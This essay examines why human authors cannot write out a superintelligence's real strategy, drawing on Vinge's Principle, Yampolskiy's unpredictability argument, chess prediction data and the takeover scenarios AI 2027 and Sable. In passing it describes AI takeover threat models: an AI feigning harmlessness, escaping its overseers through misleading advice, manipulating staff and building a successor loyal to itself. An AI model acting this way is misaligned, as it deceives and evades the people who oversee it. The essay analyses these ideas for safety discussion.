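# Why human authors cannot write a superintelligence's actual strategy

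## Takeover stories and the claim that a superhuman mind cannot be written

A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy. Some researchers expect that such an AI would take control of the world from humanity, and that people might not survive. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

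That prediction describes an outcome, meaning the state of the world that an agent's actions lead to. It does not supply a plan, meaning the sequence of actions that leads there. Similarly, a woman whose brother has promised to be home for Christmas knows the outcome but may not know which trains he will take. People also use "doom" for different outcomes. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

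A takeover story is a step-by-step account, written by people, of how an AI might take control from humanity. Two well-known examples from 2025 are the scenario *AI 2027* and the tale of an AI named Sable in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a hostile assessment, singles out the same two publications in that year's resurgence of claims about existential risk.

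People write these stories largely because critics ask for them. In September 2026 the question "how, exactly?" was widespread in the general press. Axios published an explainer on the 9th, and Brown (2026) covered the same subject for Scripps News eight days later in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. A sceptic, Archer (2026), followed with *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?* He grants for the sake of argument that an AI goes rogue, becomes vastly smarter than people and decides to kill all eight billion of them, but he still asks how it would do so, since ending civilisation is much easier than killing every human being. Specialists raise the question too. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that they have not settled and perhaps cannot settle, including whether a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with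 what people want, would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity.

Answering the critics has not ended the dispute. The essay *On thinking about AI risks concretely* describes a familiar cycle in these debates. Someone offers a semi-plausible scenario, such as one with nanobots, and someone else gives reasons why it would not work. Someone then replies that the objector is missing the point, and the cycle repeats.

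People who tell stories about an AI takeover often add that a real superintelligence would not follow the story, because it would do something no human could have written. To a critic, this looks evasive, because the storyteller offers a concrete plan and then appeals to mystery as soon as anyone finds a flaw in it. There is a reason for the caveat, though, and whether the criticism is fair depends on what the caveat claims. The idea is much older than the present debate and began as advice to a science fiction writer.

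### Campbell's letter

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. The first story he sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!", appeared in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes the story's hero as a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence and a link to a computer. The natural next step was a story about the first human to receive a similar enhancement.

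Vinge never wrote that sequel. In his comments on "Bookworm, Run!" in the 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, he recalls that he once tried something similar and John W. Campbell, *Analog*'s editor, turned it down. Campbell's letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded from this that superhuman characters should be kept offstage, or shown as children or in disguise.

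The letter is weak evidence. It is one editor's verdict on one manuscript, and Vinge quotes only its opening, which contains no argument. Vinge's own reflection goes further. He writes that he had set out to do a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". A writer can extrapolate a faster ship or a cleverer chimpanzee and still think every character's thoughts. The method stops working once the technology produces a mind greater than the writer's own, and Vinge held that this is always true, for every writer.

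Vinge soon applied the lesson to history as well as fiction. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* traces the word in this sense to a short piece he published in *Omni* in January 1983. There he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which no outside observer can see into. He added that the idea already troubled science-fiction writers, because anyone setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. Twenty years later he was still telling interviewers, including Jayme Lynn Blaschke, that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it.

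The fullest statement of the claim is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He started from the work of the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s had defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Vinge thought that Good had seen this runaway improvement but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Writers of technically careful science fiction, he wrote, had felt those consequences first, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been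 able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most diligent extrapolations led to it in the near future.

James Wallace Harris, on the blog Classics of Science Fiction, calls it silly to suppose that nobody can describe a superintelligence just because nobody knows what being one is like. Harris points out that Campbell himself had published stories about space travel decades before NASA and about atomic bombs before 1945, as well as A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, which has superhuman characters. Harris also cites Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, whose hero becomes a genius after an operation.

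Harris is right that authors can write *about* superhuman minds, and Campbell's "you can't" overstates the case. A story about an atomic bomb needs the explosion, but its author can leave out the bomb's design. Keyes similarly reports outcomes when he tells readers that his hero masters languages and triumphs academically. But an author has to devise any strategy that a character follows step by step on the page. So the objection doesn't refute a narrower version of Campbell's verdict, that a writer can state what a superhuman mind achieves but will have trouble writing out how.

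For a novelist this is a problem of craft, but more is at stake when the story is supposed to inform people about a real danger. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang distinguishes the two cases in an essay excerpted by (Roughly) Daily. He writes that superintelligence, as a purely fictional idea, limits the kinds of narrative one can tell about it, but that for people who imagine it as something that could really exist, it becomes an end to human narratives altogether. A takeover story is a human narrative about a superintelligence that could really exist, offered as a reason to worry.

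### Three claims that people run together

People say "a real superintelligence would do something no human could have written," or something similar, to make at least three different claims.

- **The prediction claim.** Authors cannot say in advance which plan a superintelligence would actually follow.
- **The understatement claim.** The stories show less than a superintelligence could do. The real thing would be faster, or surer, or would need fewer lucky breaks.
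- **The misdescription claim.** The stories get the character of its behaviour wrong. They show a war, say, where the real thing would bargain or simply leave.

The misdescription claim has to be about the *kind* of plan or outcome. If one wrong detail were enough to make a story a misdescription, the claim would be the same as the prediction claim, since any author who fails to predict a plan gets some detail wrong.

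A chess example shows that the prediction claim can be true while the other two are false. A grandmaster who tried to write down in advance every move a six-year-old would make the day after learning the rules would get most of them wrong. Yet the script would hardly understate the child's ability; if anything, its moves would be too good. It could also describe the game correctly, by showing the child leaving pieces undefended and losing quickly. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend), makes the general point. An AI might constantly surprise people by searching among options they find hard to handle, while being less competent than they are overall. The entry suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this pattern.

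A defender of the stories will answer that a superintelligence surprises people for the opposite reason, because it plays better. This is the usual argument for the prediction claim, known as Vinge's Principle. Anyone who could foresee every move of a stronger player could play as well as that player. But the understatement claim also requires that plans better than the story's exist. In noughts and crosses, no plan is better than the basic strategy, so even a perfect machine can only draw against a person who knows it. The real world is vastly more complicated, which makes it plausible that better plans exist there, but a superintelligence's unpredictability doesn't establish that they do.

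Vinge's 1993 paper gives a reason to believe that human stories understate superintelligence, and perhaps misdescribe it as well. He asks the reader to imagine being a prisoner in a house, with limited contact with the outside, whose masters think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters is nearly two years for the prisoner, who would have ample time to come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to escape. Vinge does not say what the advice would be. Weak superhumanity is his term for a humanlike mind that runs fast like this. Strong superhumanity would be more than speed, and he asks whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of doggy living. He observes that most speculation about superintelligence seems to assume the weak kind.

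If his observation also holds for takeover stories, the kind of mind in the story matters a good deal. A fast human-like mind's only advantage over a human author is time, so an author with enough years and colleagues could in principle work out the same plan, and Campbell's "neither can anyone else" would be an exaggeration. If the mind is strongly superhuman, the extra years might help the author as little as they would help the dog.

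A story can also misdescribe a superintelligence without understating its power, a possibility that sceptics of extermination like to raise. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, agrees with the storytellers that a superintelligence would have strategies people probably cannot imagine, but questions why it would choose to kill everyone. It could negotiate, deter, make itself indispensable, or leave for the far larger resources beyond Earth. If it did one of these, a story that ended in extinction would credit it with enough power but be wrong about how it used that power. Kornetzke's list does not show that any of these options is likely, and several options on it, such as manipulating people or becoming impossible to control, would still count as a takeover. It does show that an appeal to unimaginable strategies does not automatically favour either side.

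A critic who finds a flaw in a takeover story needs to know which claim the storyteller is relying on. If it is only the prediction claim, the flaw does little harm to the storyteller's case, because nobody promised that the details were right, but the claim also implies nothing about how powerful the machine would be. If it is the understatement claim, the storyteller can reply that a better plan would avoid the flaw, but must then give some reason to think such a plan exists. The misdescription claim is awkward for people who issue warnings, because it counts against their own story as much as against the critic's expectations.

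### Writing a plan beforehand and understanding it afterwards

People also easily confuse the claim that no human could have written a superintelligence's strategy with the much stronger claim that no human could understand it. Many things that nobody foresaw are easy to explain once they have happened.

The entry *Strong uncontainability* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI-safety researchers, uses the example of someone in the tenth century who wants a cooler house. People of the time could suggest solutions, some of them clever, such as building where the weather is colder or diverting a stream through the living room. A neighbour who would never have thought of the stream would see at once why it should work. Nobody would think of an air conditioner. Even if someone happened to imagine the exact blueprint, it would look like a pointless box, because how it works depends on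 facts nobody knew then, such as how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. The householder could follow the explanation once given those facts, but no amount of patient teaching would enable a chimpanzee to follow it.

Someone who failed to think of the stream, the air conditioner or the chimpanzee's air conditioner could not have written it down beforehand, but the three differ in how well they can be understood once shown. An agent is strongly uncontainable, in the entry's sense, if some of its plans are like the air conditioner, in that people shown the exact strategy would not expect it to succeed until someone told them more about the world. The entry leaves open whether a superintelligence would also have plans that nobody could explain to a human, even after the event.

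The middle case has arguments on both sides. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and past discoveries about how to exploit it have often come as a surprise. People in the tenth century did not foresee the twentieth, although they had the same kind of brain, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the relevant laws. On the other hand, some domains are well understood. No agent, however clever, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Recognisability therefore depends on the domain, and a takeover would presumably depend largely on human psychology and institutions, which people understand least.

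*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defends the pessimistic answer about explanation. It accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating one, but argues that both could require far more than the smartest human has. However, it defines incomprehensibility strictly, as the inability of any human to *completely* understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. By that standard, most people don't comprehend their own cars, yet they can tell when the brakes have failed. Partial understanding is still useful, and *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) argues for preserving it even if superintelligence arrives. A society that keeps its mathematicians has people who can notice that a proof is incomplete, or that its formal version answers the wrong question, although none of them could have produced the result.

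If a superintelligence's plan resembled the stream, people who noticed it halfway through might see where it was heading and have some chance to act, but if it resembled the air conditioner, they could watch every step and see nothing wrong. A plan may also look obvious in hindsight even though nobody alive at the time could have written it down.

Humans write all takeover stories before any takeover has happened, so each story contains a plan that a person could think of in advance. The people who tell these stories often say that the real plan would be different. Those who say this cannot be offering the story as a forecast of what the machine will do. This raises the question of what a written plan is evidence of, if the real plan cannot be written.

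## Why predicting every move would require equal skill

What a written plan is evidence of depends partly on how strong the argument is that no human author could write a superintelligence's actual plan. That argument rests on Vinge's Principle, the claim that in a rich domain people cannot predict exactly what an agent smarter than they are will do. A domain is rich for a given predictor if it is too complicated for them to already know the best action. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* treats the principle as the non-fiction form of the novelists' rule that a character cannot be significantly smarter than the author.

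Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the standard example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Suppose a club player, Anna, claims to know what Deep Blue would do. The argument against her has six steps.

1. Suppose Anna can name, in every position, the move Deep Blue would make.
2. Anyone who can name a move can play it.
3. How well a person plays chess depends only on the moves she plays.
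4. So Anna could play as well as Deep Blue.
5. But Anna cannot play as well as Deep Blue.
6. So there is at least one position in which Anna cannot name Deep Blue's move.

Knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win doesn't help Anna predict its exact moves. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* includes in its definition that the weaker party fails to predict the stronger party's exact actions even when it knows the stronger party's goals. Even Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to predict its moves when they made it better at chess than they were, although they could be confident that it would usually win.

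### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives a version of this argument that covers superintelligence in general. He argues by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

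Yampolskiy's proof establishes that no person can predict all of a superintelligence's specific decisions. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will take. The proof does not rule out partial prediction, because a person who foresees a tenth of the machine's decisions can make only that tenth, which does not make her its equal. Yampolskiy accepts this, and writes that unpredictability is compatible with statistical prediction that beats chance.

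The proof also compares the machine only with individual people, so as written it doesn't rule out that ten thousand specialists who spend a year on one decision could get it right. Defining a superintelligence as smarter than all of humanity working together could fix this, but the proof would then apply only to machines that meet that higher standard.

Someone who could predict all of an AI's decisions would be as smart as the AI only in the sense that she could say what to do in its place. She would match it as a strategist without having any of its power. In chess, choosing a move and making it are practically the same thing, but someone who correctly foresaw that an AI would run a million copies of itself could not do the same. Matching the AI as a strategist is enough for the argument, because an author needs only to know the plan.

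Other impossibility results sound similar but don't depend on who is smarter. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that for any algorithm that labels agents "safe" or "unsafe", there is an agent it always mislabels. The agent runs the algorithm on a description of itself, then makes a harmless request if the verdict is "unsafe" and a harmful one if the verdict is "safe". A very simple program could do this to a very sophisticated predictor.

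In an essay for a contest on AI risk, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out a weakness in an earlier result of this type. The same reasoning implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator, yet engineers make reliable calculators. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue instead that if a simple procedure could predict with certainty what an intelligent system would decide, the system could run that procedure on itself and know its decision before deliberating, which they think is impossible. They concede that this does not rule out probabilistic prediction. For example, a person can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking it through.

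Several arguments imply that predicting every move with certainty is impossible. Only Vinge's Principle connects this to the predictor's lesser skill, and none of the arguments rules out a good guess.

### How much a weaker player can predict

Guessing some of a stronger player's moves is easy. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, ran chess programs of very different strengths on roughly 4.5 million positions from online games and counted how often each pair chose the same move. The strongest was Stockfish, a leading chess program, set to look fifteen half-moves ahead. Stockfish set to look one half-move ahead matched its move 45% of the time, and a program trained to imitate amateurs of well below average strength matched it 42% of the time.

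The principle also doesn't limit the percentage of moves a weaker player could predict. A player who matched Deep Blue on 39 out of 40 moves but gave away her queen on the other would have predicted 97.5% of its play and would probably still lose.

Equal skill doesn't guarantee successful prediction either. Leela, a strong program built on a different design, agreed with the strongest Stockfish only 47% of the time, hardly more than the version that looks one half-move ahead. Stockfish at a depth of eleven agreed 69% of the time. Similarity of method seems to matter at least as much as strength here, which is awkward for Yampolskiy's suggested rule of thumb that surprise is proportionate to the gap in intelligence. (The agreement rate is a crude measure of surprise, since it counts a switch between two equally good moves as a complete miss.)

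Some moves that a weaker player gets right are ones that anyone would get right. In noughts and crosses the best play is common knowledge, so the principle does not apply. Parts of a chess game are similar. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, call a position forcing when only one move prevents a quick defeat or preserves an advantage, and their model assigns that move a high probability for any player of sufficient skill. An author can also predict some of an AI's forced moves. An AI that runs on computers needs electricity, so a story in which it secures a supply is right about that much, however clever the AI is.

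Regan and his co-authors also found, though, that people steer their games towards positions with fewer reasonable options, while computers playing each other keep more options open. If this carries over to other kinds of strategy, a superintelligence would face fewer forced moves than a writer who extrapolates from human conflicts would expect.

A predictor can also rule out some actions without knowing which one an agent will take. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contains a theorem about what an observer can infer from an AI's past behaviour about its decisions in a changed environment. She can sometimes prove that the AI will not make certain decisions. In the paper's medical example, she cannot rule out any decision, because the AI's past behaviour fits two different internal models of the world that favour different decisions.

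Finally, the principle concerns prediction without machine help. Anyone can predict Stockfish perfectly by running a copy of it, which is how people cheat at online chess. A reader commenting on the Arbital page asks whether a person could also work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In principle she could, but it would take far too long, and the skill would lie in the procedure she was following. This exception doesn't help someone writing a takeover story, who has no superintelligence to run. If she consults a present-day AI model, the predictor is the writer plus the model, and the principle applies to the pair as long as a superintelligence would be smarter than both together.

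### Forty moves in a row

A story strings many moves together, and this is where a respectable guessing rate stops being much use. Suppose an author writes down forty consecutive moves for a stronger player and has an even chance of being right about each, independently of the others. The chance that the whole line is right is

0.5^40 ≈ 0.0000000000009,

or about one in a trillion. If she is right 90% of the time, the chance is still only about 1.5%. For an even chance of getting the whole line right she would need to be right about 98.3% of the time on each move.

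Both inputs are fair. Regan and his co-authors found that tournament games contain about 35 moves per player after the first eight turns, and an even chance per move is slightly better than the weak programs managed against Stockfish. The calculation overstates the chance of success because it ignores the opponent's replies, which someone writing the game beforehand must also supply. The best program that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained to predict human moves was right about 53% of the time. Adding forty replies at even odds lowers the chance to about one in a trillion trillion.

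But the calculation is a poor guide to how much the author's errors would matter, because many moves make no difference. For this reason, *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling At Chess* (Regan, 2024) counts both how often a player chooses the move that the computer lists first and how often she chooses that move or another of equal value. If twenty of the forty moves are forced and the author gets those right, her chance of getting all forty right rises to about one in a million. If the outcome depends on five moves and the rest are interchangeable, her chance of getting those five right is one in 32.

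The moves of a plan also depend on one another, so the assumption of independence is wrong. An author's predictions for a whole run of moves will be right or wrong together, depending on whether the author sees that the stronger player is preparing an attack on the king. With an even chance of predicting each move, the chance of predicting them all could be as high as one half if the errors always occurred together. Most plans presumably fall between that case and full independence.

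A system's large-scale behaviour can sometimes be predicted even when its exact steps cannot. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. For some of these, the only way to find the exact pattern is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld nevertheless found simpler rules that reproduce the large-scale behaviour and ignore the small-scale details. Whether a superintelligence's strategy would have a similarly predictable outline is an open question, and the one-in-a-trillion figure is not evidence either way.

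### Finding a plan and recognising one

Step 1 of the argument against Anna is about whether she can name a move before she sees it, not how well she can judge it afterwards. She may try for an hour to solve a checkmate-in-five problem and fail, then read the printed solution and be convinced within a minute.

This ability doesn't let Anna predict Deep Blue's move by listing the legal moves and picking the best, even though chess positions rarely have more than fifty. The merit of a move may show only many moves later, so to judge it she would have to search for the continuation herself. Recognition also doesn't distinguish between several good moves. She might correctly approve of three and have no idea which one Deep Blue would choose.

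Someone can also predict a strategy without recognising that it is better than their own. A commenter on the forum post *more on predicting agents* imagines Alice, who favours teamwork, and Bob, who favours independence. Each knows what the other will do and thinks it a mistake. One of them has the better strategy, and the other could copy it but won't. This is a gap in the idea that whoever can predict a strategy will perform equally well. It is a small one for Vinge's Principle, which requires only that the predictor *could* perform equally well. Anna, by contrast, knows that Deep Blue is the better player, and would do well to copy its moves even when they looked bad to her.

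A takeover plan is harder to judge than a chess move. The rules of chess fix every legal reply, so readers can check whether a checkmate is sound, but no such rules determine whether a particular official would believe a particular lie. Readers have to go by plausibility, which can mislead them. Sensible people in the tenth century would have rejected the air conditioner, even though it works, and readers today may accept a cunning-sounding plan that depends on something that would never happen.

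### Options that nobody has listed

Not knowing an agent's options is worse than being unable to predict which one it will choose. Arbital uses the term "cognitive uncontainability" for cases where people cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and can't do.

Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, since the novice can list the legal moves but cannot imagine all the ways of combining them. It is easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't physically interfere with the board. A superintelligence acting in the wider world would be uncontainable there, where it matters most, and people could not block all its options one by one because they could not think of them all.

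An AI that is less capable than people overall can be uncontainable too, because people search by habit and the AI may not share their habits. An engineer designing a circuit treats each transistor as a switch, and so never considers most of the physically possible arrangements, which make no sense if transistors are only switches. The Alignment Forum's entry *rich domain* mentions an old case in which an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by random variation and selection, was meant to produce a clock circuit but used the transistors to form a radio. The program had no knowledge of electronics, so no engineering habits kept it from trying such arrangements.

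Unpredictability can also have causes other than greater intelligence. In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, a visitor whose friend is driving to the airport cannot predict a single turn because the visitor does not know the city, and the friend needn't be any cleverer than the visitor. Another commenter on *more on predicting agents* observes that a random number generator is harder to predict than any chess champion but is not intelligent at all.

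Vinge's Principle therefore runs in one direction only: superior skill in a rich domain implies surprises, but surprises do not imply superior skill.

### Is real-world strategy a rich domain?

All of this assumes that the contest for control of the world is more like chess than noughts and crosses. The *rich domain* entry sets two conditions. The space of strategies must be too large and irregular for people to find all the best ones, and the known workings of the domain must not let people easily rule out particular events or achievements. AISafety.info requires only one of the two, and gives chess as an example of the first and geopolitics as an example of the second. The looser version fits the argument better, because chess on a closed board is the principle's standard example even though its rules are perfectly known and allow many things to be ruled out.

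The best argument that real-world strategy is rich is that ordinary things are connected to many other ordinary things, and each connection is a possible route to the goal. Even chess isn't a closed game when people play it in a room. The entry *real is rich* lists things a player could do besides move pieces, such as annoying the opponent, bribing the referee, or switching pieces while nobody is looking. In any conflict between an AI and people, one of those connections is human psychology, which people understand poorly. According to AISafety.info, any domain in which people keep discovering better strategies must be rich, and people still find new ways to deceive each other and break into computers.

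However, having many options does not guarantee that greater intelligence will find a better one. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a rich problem as one where more computing power yields improvements on the best solution so far. Its counterexample is a perfectly flat valley with a single peak in the middle that is too hard to find. A superintelligence that searched the valley might do no better than a person. Roulette allows endless sequences of bets, but on a fair wheel no amount of thought makes any of them profitable. Parts of politics and war could be similar. If events depend on accidents and the reactions of millions of people, a forty-step plan may fail at step six whoever wrote it, and the best available strategy may be short, robust and already known. Physics also imposes limits. Michael Nielsen, a physicist whom Yampolskiy quotes, proposes using physical laws to rule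 out some possibilities even for a world with dominant AI.

The case for richness is the stronger of the two, because the objection would have to hold nearly everywhere. An AI could avoid the parts of the world that resemble roulette and work in those where thinking helps, such as computer security and persuasion. But the case supports only a fairly modest claim. *Real is rich* gives a probability of at least one third that a superintelligence with more than the most restricted options is cognitively uncontainable. According to Arbital, the improvements that make a problem rich can be "large or small".

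The prediction claim requires only small improvements on the author's plan, because a superintelligence that can find a slightly better one has a reason to depart from the story. The understatement claim requires larger improvements, since a slightly better plan might save the machine a week and leave its chances of success about the same as in the story. In chess, play far stronger than that of the best humans is possible. Regan gives a rating of 2800 for a world-championship-level player and 3544 for a recent version of Stockfish. At face value, those ratings imply that the player would score about 1.4 points in a hundred games against Stockfish. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the strategy of taking over a world.

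## How authors write minds cleverer than their own, and what this does to the story

Without such a measurement, anyone who wants to show a superintelligence taking over has to make up its strategy. Novelists have been inventing minds cleverer than their own for much longer than AI researchers have, and their methods work well enough in fiction. But each method has a drawback, which matters more when the author wants readers to believe the events could really happen.

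### Characters who stay out of the way

Vinge advised keeping superhuman characters offstage, or showing them as children, as Wilmar Shiras does in *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as Campbell does in "The Idealists". He added the option of making the superhuman senile, which Campbell had never mentioned to him, and recalled an episode of the television comedy *Quark* that did this. All these devices give the character a reason not to use its full ability where the reader can see it.

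In "Bookworm, Run!", Vinge makes the superhuman character childlike. He recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2002) that in 1962, as a high-school senior, he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link to a computer, but his younger sister said the plot sounded dull except for the part about the chimpanzee. In the story, the chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, has access to every file the US government holds because nobody cut a temporary connection. A scientist puts his emotional maturity at that of a nine-year-old. When Norman needs a fact, manuals and contract numbers flood his mind, and Vinge prints them. Norman knows the stall speed of the light aircraft he steals, but he stalls it anyway. His superhuman ability is his memory, which an author can supply by inventing documents, so Vinge never has to give him a plan that a bright child couldn't make.

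Vinge later built the restriction into the setting of his *Zones of Thought* series. The maximum possible intelligence, even for machines, is lower closer to the centre of the galaxy, so he can set scenes where the minds are limited enough for him to write.

The offstage method is still in use. *Experiments With Fable's Fiction* contains a story by Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, whose narrator is a human jester to the mind that runs the world. Asked whether his job achieves anything, he admits he doesn't know, because in thirty-one years he has received only courteous replies. Since the story shows none of the ruling mind's thinking, readers can imagine it to be as clever as they like.

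A takeover story can't rely on this for long, because critics asked how the machine would win, and a story where it wins offstage shows them the outcome but not the plan. Disguise is more useful. An AI whose goals conflict with its makers' has an obvious reason to look harmless, so the author can spend many chapters showing it behave like an ordinary product.

### What an author can do that the character cannot

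An author who does show the cleverer mind directly has some advantages over it, including time. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven has observed that an author can spend months on a puzzle that the hero solves in seconds. If an author spends a thousand hours on a decision that the character makes in a minute, the character seems to think 60,000 times as fast as the author.

Authors also know how the story ends. Yudkowsky, in his guide to writing intelligent characters, points out that an author can plant whatever the hero will need in an earlier chapter and include only puzzles the hero can solve. A mystery writer who picks the murderer first and then adds muddy boots as a clue needs much less insight than a detective who has to identify the murderer from the boots.

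Finally, authors control the world. Many ideas that seem excellent fail when somebody tries them, but an author can declare that this one works.

These advantages can make a character seem much cleverer than the author, although Yudkowsky warns that "You cannot get something for nothing." They don't give the author ideas that he or she wouldn't have had in any amount of time. An author who works for a thousand hours can write what a person could think of in a thousand hours, which is enough for the weak superhumanity that Vinge described, a humanlike mind running fast. Hindsight doesn't help with strong superhumanity. A tenth-century author could not plant the parts of an air conditioner in chapter two, because nobody then knew what the parts were.

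Authors cannot imitate even a character's speed of thought once that character is a large population of AIs. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025), describes 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 running at about 50 times human thinking speed. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million people, or about 41,000 person-years a day. If the scenario's five authors had thought day and night for a year, they would have done about as much thinking as Agent-4's copies do in ten seconds.

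All of these advantages are fair in a novel, but some are a problem when the story is offered as evidence. Planning time does no harm, because a plan that took a person six months is still a plan, and a faster mind could find it sooner. Hindsight and control of the world are more of a problem, because critics want to know whether the plan would work, and the author has simply decided that it does. If the author leaves a door unlocked in chapter three, the machine's escape in chapter nine shows only that it could get out if somebody left the door unlocked.

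### Two scenarios from 2025

*AI 2027* aimed for predictive accuracy, while calling the task impossible and comparing it to predicting how a third world war would go. Its writers worked one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In a tabletop exercise, players typically take the parts of governments and companies and decide how each would respond. The author therefore controls less of the world, but people still have to invent the AI's moves.

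The team's confidence falls as the story goes on. Up to the end of 2026 they mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 AI starts to speed up AI research, and they think the climb past human ability could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower than they show. By October 2027 they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most domains, a task they liken to predicting "the chess moves of a player who is much better than us".

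They keep guessing because they think a vaguer story would be much less valuable. They could have said only that a sufficiently intelligent system would find some way to win, but they write that having to name each step gave them a much better sense of the strategic landscape. Naming the steps also lets a reader who disagrees say where the story first goes wrong, and they planned to give prizes for the best rival scenarios. Kokotajlo got many things wrong in his earlier scenario, from August 2021, but he foresaw sweeping controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. That is a respectable record for forecasts of what people and companies will do, but it doesn't test guesses about a mind better than the forecaster's, because no such mind was involved.

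The guess is modest, and an ambitious deputy could have thought of it. Agent-4 stays useful, earns more responsibility and waits to design its successor, which it intends to make loyal to itself instead of to the company's rules. It does not try to break out of its data centre. The company's researchers find evidence against Agent-4 anyway, and the story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

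Yudkowsky and Soares claim less for their Sable scenario. *Resources for Part II*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that it "isn't a prediction". Each choice they made may seem plausible, but even a few such choices make the whole path very unlikely. They hope the scenario shows how the arguments in the first part of the book fit together, and they say their case rests on those arguments.

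*Why did you pick this setup?* says the setup is "plausible and easy to write". The story is set in the near future because a later start would have required more invented history. The piece describes Sable's route as an arbitrary choice among many that lead to the same place, and lists other ways the story could have begun. In one, AI progress stalls for a decade until somebody finds a better algorithm. In another, there is no breakthrough, and AI spreads gradually through the economy until, one ordinary day, the machines could push humanity aside if they acted together.

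A wrong detail in *AI 2027* is therefore a forecasting error that anyone can check once the date has passed, while a wrong detail in the Sable story matters only if the other routes have the same flaw.

### An AI as the author

In 2025 a user asked GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, for a short story about the singularity, and liked the result enough to edit and publish it. *Sable diff*, a line-by-line comparison of the two versions, counts 288 removals and 314 additions. Some are small, such as the addition of "In truth" to the first sentence. The user estimated that he had changed 12 to 15% of the text and almost none of the AI's dialogue.

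The AI in this story is also called Sable. It opens a chat window to the night staff of a data centre and tells them that it has spread across three continents and pays for computing time by trading. It has also foreseen that a warehouse manager in Seville will eat a bad oyster. The story never explains how anyone could foresee this, so GPT-5 didn't need a method for predicting it. The story does explain one manoeuvre, in which the AI writes a proposal that saves money and a finance chief approves it at two in the morning, but a competent swindler could have done the same. The AI also tells the staff that it is very young, which is another use of Vinge's advice about children.

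So this AI author used the same methods as the human ones, as we might expect, because Vinge's Principle concerns the gap between author and character, whether or not the author is human. GPT-5 was not a superintelligence, and it had learned to write largely from human text, including stories about machines taking over. Claude Fable, a newer model, still keeps the ruling mind offstage in the jester's story.

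An AI better than people at strategy could, in principle, write a plan that no person could have written, but readers would have to judge it. If the plan were like the air conditioner, they would see no reason for it to work. If the AI simplified the plan until they understood why it would work, the result might be something a person could have thought of. Readers would also be relying on a machine's account of how machines would take over, when they may doubt that machine's honesty.

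### Plans that a reader can follow

A warning has to persuade people, so authors tend to choose plans that understate what the machine could do. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible" scenario from among the plausible ones. Galvanic, the fictional company that builds Sable, could have told it to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped from the start of chapter seven to chapter nine. They consider this entirely plausible, but thought that such speed would make the fiction less believable.

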